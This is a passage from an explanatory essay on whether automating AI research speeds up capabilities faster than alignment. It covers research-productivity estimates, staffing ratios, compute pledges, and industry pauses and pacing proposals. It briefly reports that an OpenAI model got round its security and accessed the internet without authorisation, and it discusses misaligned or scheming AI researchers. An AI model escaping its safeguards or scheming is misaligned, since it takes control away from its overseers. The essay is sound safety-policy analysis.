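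His other reason looks weaker than it did in 2023, because the efficiency gains have continued. Cunningham and colleagues report that better methods reduced the compute needed to match GPT-2 on one standard measure about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, an average of about 2.5-fold a year. But the gains have taken more and more effort, and a fast-growing research workforce can hide that ideas are getting harder to find. In fields from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research.

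Some of these gains may also be available only to companies that keep adding compute. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates this with an extreme formula:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

Here A is the quality of the methods and T is the compute used for training. If T is 100, improving A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but improving it further to 1,000 has no effect until the company gets more compute. If real AI progress were anything like this, an automated researcher could produce many excellent methods that nobody had enough chips to use.

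The appendix also offers an explanation that leaves more room for faster progress. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because their companies were scaling up and wanted such methods. An automated researcher with a fixed number of chips would have a reason to look for methods that don't depend on larger scale.

### When AI speeds up only part of the research

The simple model starts at full automation, but companies will reach that point gradually, if at all. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better AI, which gets more AI research out of each chip and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. Extra copies of an AI researcher can't do those remaining tasks, just as faster coding couldn't replace the 30 hours of judgement in the flattery project. The share of human-only tasks therefore has to keep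 shrinking for the acceleration to continue. Chan and colleagues cite economic modelling in which this could happen if automation of both software and hardware research advances fast enough, but they found no data on which tasks will be automated last.

Even where AI does all the work, it may improve only some parts of the technology. Amdahl's law then limits the savings. If agents make one of two equally expensive training processes a hundred times cheaper, the total cost falls by only about half. Some parts also have little room for improvement. If a piece of code already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as fast on that chip.

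Cunningham and colleagues expect this unevenness to cause growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI can help with the part holding it back. They expect the largest gains where checking the result takes little effort, as in making a model run faster, and smaller gains in designing new kinds of network.

For the same reason, AI could become much better at improving its own training methods without becoming much better at other work. Companies might see explosive progress on their internal benchmarks but more ordinary progress in fields like biology, where researchers have to wait for living things to grow. But if an agent that was only trying to raise a benchmark score discovered a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, the gains could quickly spread to other fields.

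### Is the loop sustaining itself yet?

Cunningham and colleagues try to answer this with current figures, measuring capability on Epoch AI's capabilities index. They estimate that a model needs roughly 15% more efficient software to gain one point on the index. With a return to research of about 1, this takes roughly 15% more research effort. So the loop sustains an acceleration only if a model that scores one point higher makes research at least 15% more productive. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to raise Anthropic's research productivity by at least 15%.

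They estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point or less. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI sped up engineers, and one influential study found that it slowed them down. By spring 2026, Anthropic's own staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point, compounded. At 15% per point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

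The staff's figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold, which would be only 2% to 4% per point. Research also needs more than people's time, so making staff four times as productive doesn't produce four times as much research.

This suggests that AI has sped up research without yet making the acceleration self-sustaining. But the average could hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the recent gain would be about 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point is rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

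The threshold is no more reliable than the estimates of the return to research. If software efficiency were improving tenfold a year, the highest published estimate, and research inputs were still tripling, the threshold would fall to about 7%. Anthropic's fourfold figure would then be enough. With the 2.5-fold estimate, the threshold would rise to about 18%.

Chan and colleagues also conclude that productivity gains haven't reached the level needed for an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. This isn't an independent check, because they rely on an earlier version of Cunningham and colleagues' calculation. Parker Whitfill co-wrote that paper, the study of compute and labour, and the article that gave Chan and colleagues their values of r. Much of the evidence therefore comes from a small group using similar equations, though that is no reason to distrust the work.

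AI companies now seem to get much more out of AI research labour. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. It probably would not have increased the share that much if the models were useless. But the growth could also mean that the company was using the models for less valuable work as they became cheaper, or that the share had started close to zero.

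Forecasts differ widely. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines chips with software efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good forecasting record, gave 8%. In the title of its November 2026 update, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites, the AI Futures Project says the intelligence explosion looks like it will happen in 2027 after all. IFP, an American think tank, is more cautious in a summer 2026 report. It finds evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research but says the effect on the pace of AI progress is less well understood.

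The companies could narrow the disagreement without revealing their methods. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide their research spending between people, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI researchers, and could find no public figures for the last.

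## If both are automated together, does alignment gain or lose?

Even if capabilities research speeds up a lot, step 4 of the worry doesn't necessarily follow. Alignment researchers would have fewer months left, but AI would help them do more in each one. Leike told Filan he thought that if automation helped alignment and capabilities researchers equally, alignment would benefit "a lot more" because far fewer people were working on it.

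### What counts as helping both equally?

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people work on alignment and 2,000 on capabilities. If each group gets 10,000 AI researchers, each as good as a person, the alignment group grows 101-fold, to 10,100, while the capabilities group grows sixfold, to 12,000. Alignment goes from one researcher for every 20 in capabilities to about 17 for every 20.

Now suppose everyone instead gets AI tools that make them ten times as productive. The alignment group does the work of 1,000 people and the capabilities group does the work of 20,000. The ratio is still 1 to 20, so alignment hasn't gained relative to capabilities.

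Leike's claim therefore depends on how companies share out their AI labour. If there are N AI researchers and a share a of them work on alignment:

alignment labour / capabilities labour = (100 + aN) / (2,000 + (1 − a)N)

This ratio improves only if a is above alignment's share of the human researchers, which is 100/2,100, or about 4.8%. As N gets very large, the human researchers barely affect the ratio, and it approaches a/(1 − a). With millions of AI researchers and only 1% of them on alignment, the ratio would be about 1 to 99, down from 1 to 20 at the start.

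We can use the same numbers to calculate how the time available changes. Suppose capabilities researchers need 10,000 person-years of work to build a system that nobody yet knows how to align. Without AI help, this takes them five years.

| Share of 20,000 AI researchers on alignment | Growth in alignment labour | Growth in capabilities labour | Months until the system exists | Person-years of alignment work by then |
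|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI researchers | None | None | 60 | 500 |
| 1% | 3 times | 10.9 times | 5.5 | 140 |
| 4.8% | 10.5 times | 10.5 times | 5.7 | 500 |
| 20% | 41 times | 9 times | 6.7 | 2,300 |
| 50% | 101 times | 6 times | 10 | 8,400 |

At 4.8%, alignment researchers do as much work as they would have done without AI, but in under six months instead of five years. That is a loss if some of the work takes a fixed amount of time. Nobody can observe a year of a model's ordinary use in six months, and a company's board may not make decisions faster just because its researchers work faster. So alignment needs more than an equal speed-up to avoid losing ground.

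Extra researchers also duplicate some of one another's work. If progress grows with the square root of the labour, 101 times the labour gives about 10 times the progress, and six times the labour gives about 2.4 times. Alignment still gains ground on capabilities, but by a factor of about 4 instead of 17.

Work that AI researchers can't do is a more serious problem for Leike's claim. If the need for human judgement limits alignment researchers to 3.3 times as many projects, as in the flattery example, 10,000 AI colleagues can't raise that limit. Suppose capabilities research has clearer scores and needs people for only 10% of the work. It could then complete up to ten times as many projects, so its 10,000 AI researchers could still deliver the full sixfold increase, and alignment would fall behind despite getting half of the AI labour.

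### Which case is closest to what companies do now?

The figures on staff are poor. Transformer's estimate of about 600 safety researchers in 2025 covers the whole field, while the leading AI companies together employ thousands of people. No developer seems to publish how much of its compute goes to alignment. The compute figure will matter more as automation advances, because AI systems that do research need chips both to run and to carry out experiments. When a company divides its chips among teams, it will also be deciding how many AI researchers each team gets.

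OpenAI and Anthropic use coding agents across their research, which most resembles the scenario where everyone becomes ten times as productive. If teams can also spend their compute budgets on extra AI labour, the teams with the biggest budgets will get the most. Alignment therefore probably gains nothing relative to other machine-learning research under present practice, and may lose, though nobody outside the companies can check this without figures on compute.

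Anthropic recently moved people in the other direction. Dozens of its engineers have left capabilities work for teams on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 other employees are following, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A transfer like this adds a lot to a small group. If 150 of the 2,000 capabilities researchers in the example moved to alignment, the ratio of alignment to capabilities researchers would rise from 1:20 to about 1:7. The effect on alignment research is smaller than it would be if everyone had moved there, since some of Anthropic's engineers went to computer security.

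Alignment has one advantage that doesn't depend on numbers. Making a system safer may make it less capable or more expensive to run, but a company can accept some inefficiency in an in-house AI researcher because, as Leike told Filan, that system doesn't have to compete in the market. In the example, if safety measures halved the productivity of each of the 10,000 AI alignment researchers, alignment labour would still grow 51-fold.

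But an automated researcher used in-house does have to compete for chips. If the safer version needs twice as many to do the same work, the company has to take the extra chips from other projects, and the coding team will want them for its own work.

### Two loops

A favourable ratio does not help if a dangerous system arrives before the methods to control it. Carlsmith describes the problem as two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, better AI speeds up further improvements to AI. In the safety loop, people use AI they can safely work with to get better at handling more capable AI. Alignment research is central to the safety loop, which also includes using AI to assess risks and to make the rest of the world harder to attack.

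The capabilities loop makes a developer's best system more capable, and the safety loop raises the level of capability that the developer knows how to make safe. The developer needs that safe level to stay above the best system's capability all the way to superintelligence. The developer can speed up the safety loop or hold the capabilities loop back to keep it there.

Alignment has to keep up with capabilities at every stage, not just on average. Suppose a developer's next four systems have capabilities of 10, 20, 40 and 80 on an invented scale, and the developer can safely handle levels of 15, 30, 35 and 100 at those stages. Safety seems to have caught up by the fourth stage, but the third system was more capable than the developer could safely handle, and it probably did much of the research behind the figure of 100. If it was misaligned, the developer has no good reason to believe that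 figure.

The capabilities loop also starts more easily than the safety loop. A more capable model is usually a better ML researcher, even if nobody intended it to be. The safety loop works only if people can trust the model's help, apply it to safety and use the results. So the capabilities loop can speed up while the safety loop still depends on people, which is the case that worries Carlsmith most.

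Leike proposed handling very rapid progress by having automated alignment researchers do thousands of years' worth of work every week. Even 1,000 years of work a week would take about 52,000 AI researchers working at human speed. The companies might well have enough chips for that, but they would have to decide to use them for alignment research.

### Reserving compute or AI labour for alignment

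The simplest way to make that decision in advance is to set aside a share of compute. The best-known attempt was OpenAI's 20% pledge in 2023. Leike told Wiblin in their interview that the pledge covered a fifth of all the compute OpenAI had access to at the time or had ordered. The compute was for solving the alignment problem, not necessarily for Leike's team, so another team could use some of it to scale up a promising method.

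One listener asked whether OpenAI was increasing its investment in capabilities even faster. Leike thought the right comparison was between the pledge and OpenAI's previous spending on alignment, and he said the increase was much more than threefold.

The listener's comparison, though, is the one that matters for the race between the two loops. The pledge was a fixed amount, and compute was growing quickly. If OpenAI's compute had grown 3.3-fold a year, the recent rate for the world's stock of AI chips, the 2023 pledge would have equalled about 6% of its total after one year and 0.6% after three. So alignment could have ended up with a tiny share even if OpenAI had kept the promise in full. But people familiar with the team said it never received anything close to 20%.

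A better pledge would reserve a share of whatever compute the company has each month, define what counts as alignment, and give an outsider access to the records. It would also have to cover compute both for running AI researchers and for experiments. In 2023, Leike was confident that a good plan would get him more chips if he needed them. The reported refusals that followed are a good reason not to leave this to later negotiation.

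A company could also temporarily reserve the labour of its newest model for safety work. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic announced a version of this on November 30, 2026. For 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic won't use it for research on making future models more capable. Safety, alignment and security research are exempt.

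This helps alignment only to the extent that the new model is better than the previous one, because the capabilities teams can keep using the previous one during the two weeks. If the new model is slightly better, alignment gains very little. If it is the first that can do research without much help, two weeks with thousands of copies could help a lot, provided the alignment team has the chips and a list of experiments ready.

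The exemption also depends on telling the two kinds of research apart, which is difficult. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, points out that the company decides for itself which research is which. If the team working on flattery uses the new model to stabilise a reward model on the third day, a coding team that uses the same code could have the fix the next day.

### Delaying capabilities work once automation arrives

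Carlsmith thinks restraining capabilities remains extremely important even if people succeed in automating alignment research. He considers it extremely dangerous to rush the work in the middle of an intelligence explosion. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he treats restraint as one of three factors in developing AI safely, alongside progress on safety and the ability to assess risk.

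A delay allows far more alignment research after automation than before it. In six weeks, the 100 alignment researchers in the example do about 12 person-years of work, or nearly 1,200 with 10,000 AI colleagues. A company that can delay only once, and briefly, should therefore wait until its automated alignment researchers are working well, unless it needs the delay sooner to avoid some immediate danger. It would need to decide beforehand what will trigger the delay and accept falling behind its competitors.

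Companies haven't kept firm promises of this kind. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. That condition makes a pause least likely when several companies automate research at about the same time, which is also when they would be most tempted to rush.

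Some companies did stop work later that year. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, according to Lotz, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got round its security and accessed the internet without authorisation. Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), a Chinese business news report, adds that OpenAI also stopped evaluating those models. It reports that the company says the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage.

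These pauses show that a leading company can stop valuable work at short notice. But the September pause was a response to a specific security failure, and an automated researcher may cause no incident when it starts speeding up capabilities. A pause on evaluation can also delay alignment research, which requires testing the newest models.

Anthropic's delay in November is closer to what the argument calls for, because nothing had gone wrong. The company postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. UA.News reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by then. Smaller-scale research has continued, which will make up for only some of the lost time.

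Outsiders can't confirm much of this. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. The company had mentioned the delay in its October prospectus as a risk to investors. The blog's writer takes this as evidence that the delay is real, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

In the same article, Amodei says Anthropic had earlier held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. Holding back a product doesn't necessarily slow research, because a company can keep a model from its customers and still use it to build the next one. Only a limit on internal use would slow the capabilities loop directly.

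The 14-day rule is such a limit, though a weak one. If each generation of models took 90 days to develop and could help with the next only after a 14-day wait, the number of generations would fall from about 4.1 a year to 3.5. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would reduce the number to between 2.0 and 2.4. Either wait would have a smaller effect in practice, since work on the next generation could start with the older model.

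Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Amodei's figure of 14 days almost absurdly short. He imagines that six more generations of Claude are enough to reach a critical level of capability once AI systems begin improving themselves. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add up to 84 days. He had earlier compared Amodei's call for a slower pace to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 50 km/h instead of 90. Given Amodei's figure, he now thinks 85 km/h would have been a fairer comparison than 50.

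Amodei calls the rule an experiment and a small first step. It might become useful if Anthropic lengthened it. In the example with 10,100 alignment researchers, 84 days would allow about 2,300 person-years of work. Whether that is enough depends on how much of alignment research they can do and whether Anthropic gives them the chips.

### Speeding up only the distinctive parts

If capabilities researchers are going to automate experiments anyway, alignment teams can focus on the parts of their work that nobody else will automate. Leike planned to do this with his own team in 2023. Cotton-Barratt likewise doesn't think it's a priority to automate empirical alignment research faster.

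He does think it's important to prepare for a period when AI systems can run huge numbers of alignment experiments but can't yet decide what to measure. Better measures would be especially valuable then.

Cotton-Barratt suggests helping to automate the conceptual work itself by choosing examples of good conceptual research to train models on, building software that gets more out of existing models, and writing benchmarks for conceptual research. Even a good idea for a benchmark would help, since automated capabilities researchers might later build it and train models to do well on it. He admits that better conceptual research could also contribute to dangerous technologies, but he thinks helping to automate it is probably worth doing on balance.

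Reducing the hours of human judgement that alignment work needs would raise the limit on how much of it can be done, which adding AI researchers can't do. This approach would take less from a company than giving up a fifth of its chips, and it doesn't depend on what competitors do. It does need people with good judgement about alignment, who are scarce, and some agreement on what good conceptual work looks like.

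There is hardly any record to judge it by. In Anthropic's two published experiments, people still chose the problems and built the tests.

Carlsmith thinks it is often worth speeding up AI that is especially useful for safety, particularly where doing so overlaps little with capabilities research. But he doubts that safety teams should restrict themselves much for fear of helping capabilities, because companies already spend so much on capabilities directly that a safety team adds little. This reassurance, like Christiano's, may not hold for a team of 10,000 automated researchers.

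He also warns against starting too early. A team might spend a year building tools to get useful conceptual work out of a weak model, only for the next model to do the same work without them. Choosing better measures carries less of this risk, because the flattery team needs a good test whichever model runs its experiments.

### Agreeing on a pace

A company that holds back alone may lose its place to a less careful one. In August 2026, Siegler compared the mood to a caution flag in a motor race, but noted that the companies had no formal agreement to slow down (*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*). Proposals at the time included a White House plan to vet leading models before wide release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had also proposed a standards body to test models across the industry.

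The companies' public position changed on September 12. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough, and that companies had to slow the growth of capabilities so that prevention could keep up. This is step 4 of the worry, stated by the head of a company that is building automated researchers. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

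An endorsement doesn't bind anyone, and the companies still have to say what pace would be slow enough. On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a limit on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. The limit would rise as safety methods improve. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a Chinese version of the outlet's article, describes this as a system of levels. Before moving up to a new level, a company would have to show first that people can see and understand what the model is doing, and then that it has reliable safeguards for the risks at that level.

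That is close to Carlsmith's requirement that safety keep up at every stage. It needs a way to measure the levels, and OpenAI has suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Pachocki concedes that labs calculate it differently, which makes comparisons difficult. Post-training can also make a model a much better researcher without improving its text prediction, so a limit on perplexity could miss the gain in research ability, which is the change that matters most here.

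OpenAI hasn't said what part governments should play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Amodei (2026) is more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". He wants federal law to require outside testing, to place independent evaluators inside companies, and to limit how fast AI can improve itself. The evaluators might be able to check how a company uses a new model during a waiting period, which outsiders can't do now.

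A law would also remove the antitrust risk of a voluntary slowdown. UA.News notes that regulators might treat an agreement between competitors to slow down as a cartel, and that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. Not everyone in the industry wants such a law. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down, and his company would sell fewer chips if it did.

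An American law wouldn't bind companies in China. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, and that America's lead over China is much shorter than that. His group, the AI Futures Project, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international agreement. Under its plan, if China seemed determined to race anyway, America would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

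Their disagreement is partly about automated alignment research. Lifland says his estimate already allows for the companies' plans, which he calls nebulous, to speed up safety research with AI. In the example, six months of work by 10,100 alignment researchers equals about 50 years of work by the original 100. If many years of slowdown are still necessary, much of the work must be work that AI systems can't do, that people can't trust them to do, or that takes a fixed amount of time. The hidden errors that worry Bowkis and colleagues are a reason to take this possibility seriously, but nobody has measured how much of the work fits these descriptions.

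### Does the plan mostly give companies permission?

Some critics think the main effect of the plan is to let companies build dangerous systems with a clear conscience. A company can say that it needs a more capable model to do alignment research, train the model, and then use it for everything else. Carlsmith lists this objection himself, as "Cover", and agrees that it could happen. He replies that people should judge whether the plan would work separately from how others might misuse the idea, and that if the plan is the best way forward, they should say so and try to prevent the misuse in other ways.

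That is a good answer to someone who rejects the plan only because companies might abuse it, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether to believe a company that says it is following the plan. The version Carlsmith defends requires enough time, compute and staff for alignment. He also thinks that a company that found itself relying on actively scheming AI systems should first look for a different plan, such as holding back capabilities. A company that cited only the need for better models would leave out most of his argument.

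A related objection is that competing to be the safest company speeds up the race. Anthropic hopes to show that responsible practices are possible and so push its competitors to adopt them. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this sometimes works. Amodei describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies often become more interested in it. But Zvi argues that by racing towards superintelligence to set an example, Anthropic also encourages others to race, and that it could set the same example from second place.

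A developer in second place would still need access to a capable model to automate its alignment research, though not necessarily the most capable one. In Anthropic's trial, Sonnet 5 made useful progress on aligning a slightly stronger model. This weakens the argument that a company must lead in capabilities to do good alignment research, but if a company is far behind, its methods might not work on the leader's models.

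Anthropic's behaviour will soon provide some evidence. It has said it will start training its next model in January 2027 only if it is satisfied with its progress on safety by then. If it publishes what it was waiting for and an outside evaluator confirms the result, the delay will look like the restraint Carlsmith asks for. If training starts on schedule with no explanation, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the safeguards were ready or the company had waited as long as it could.
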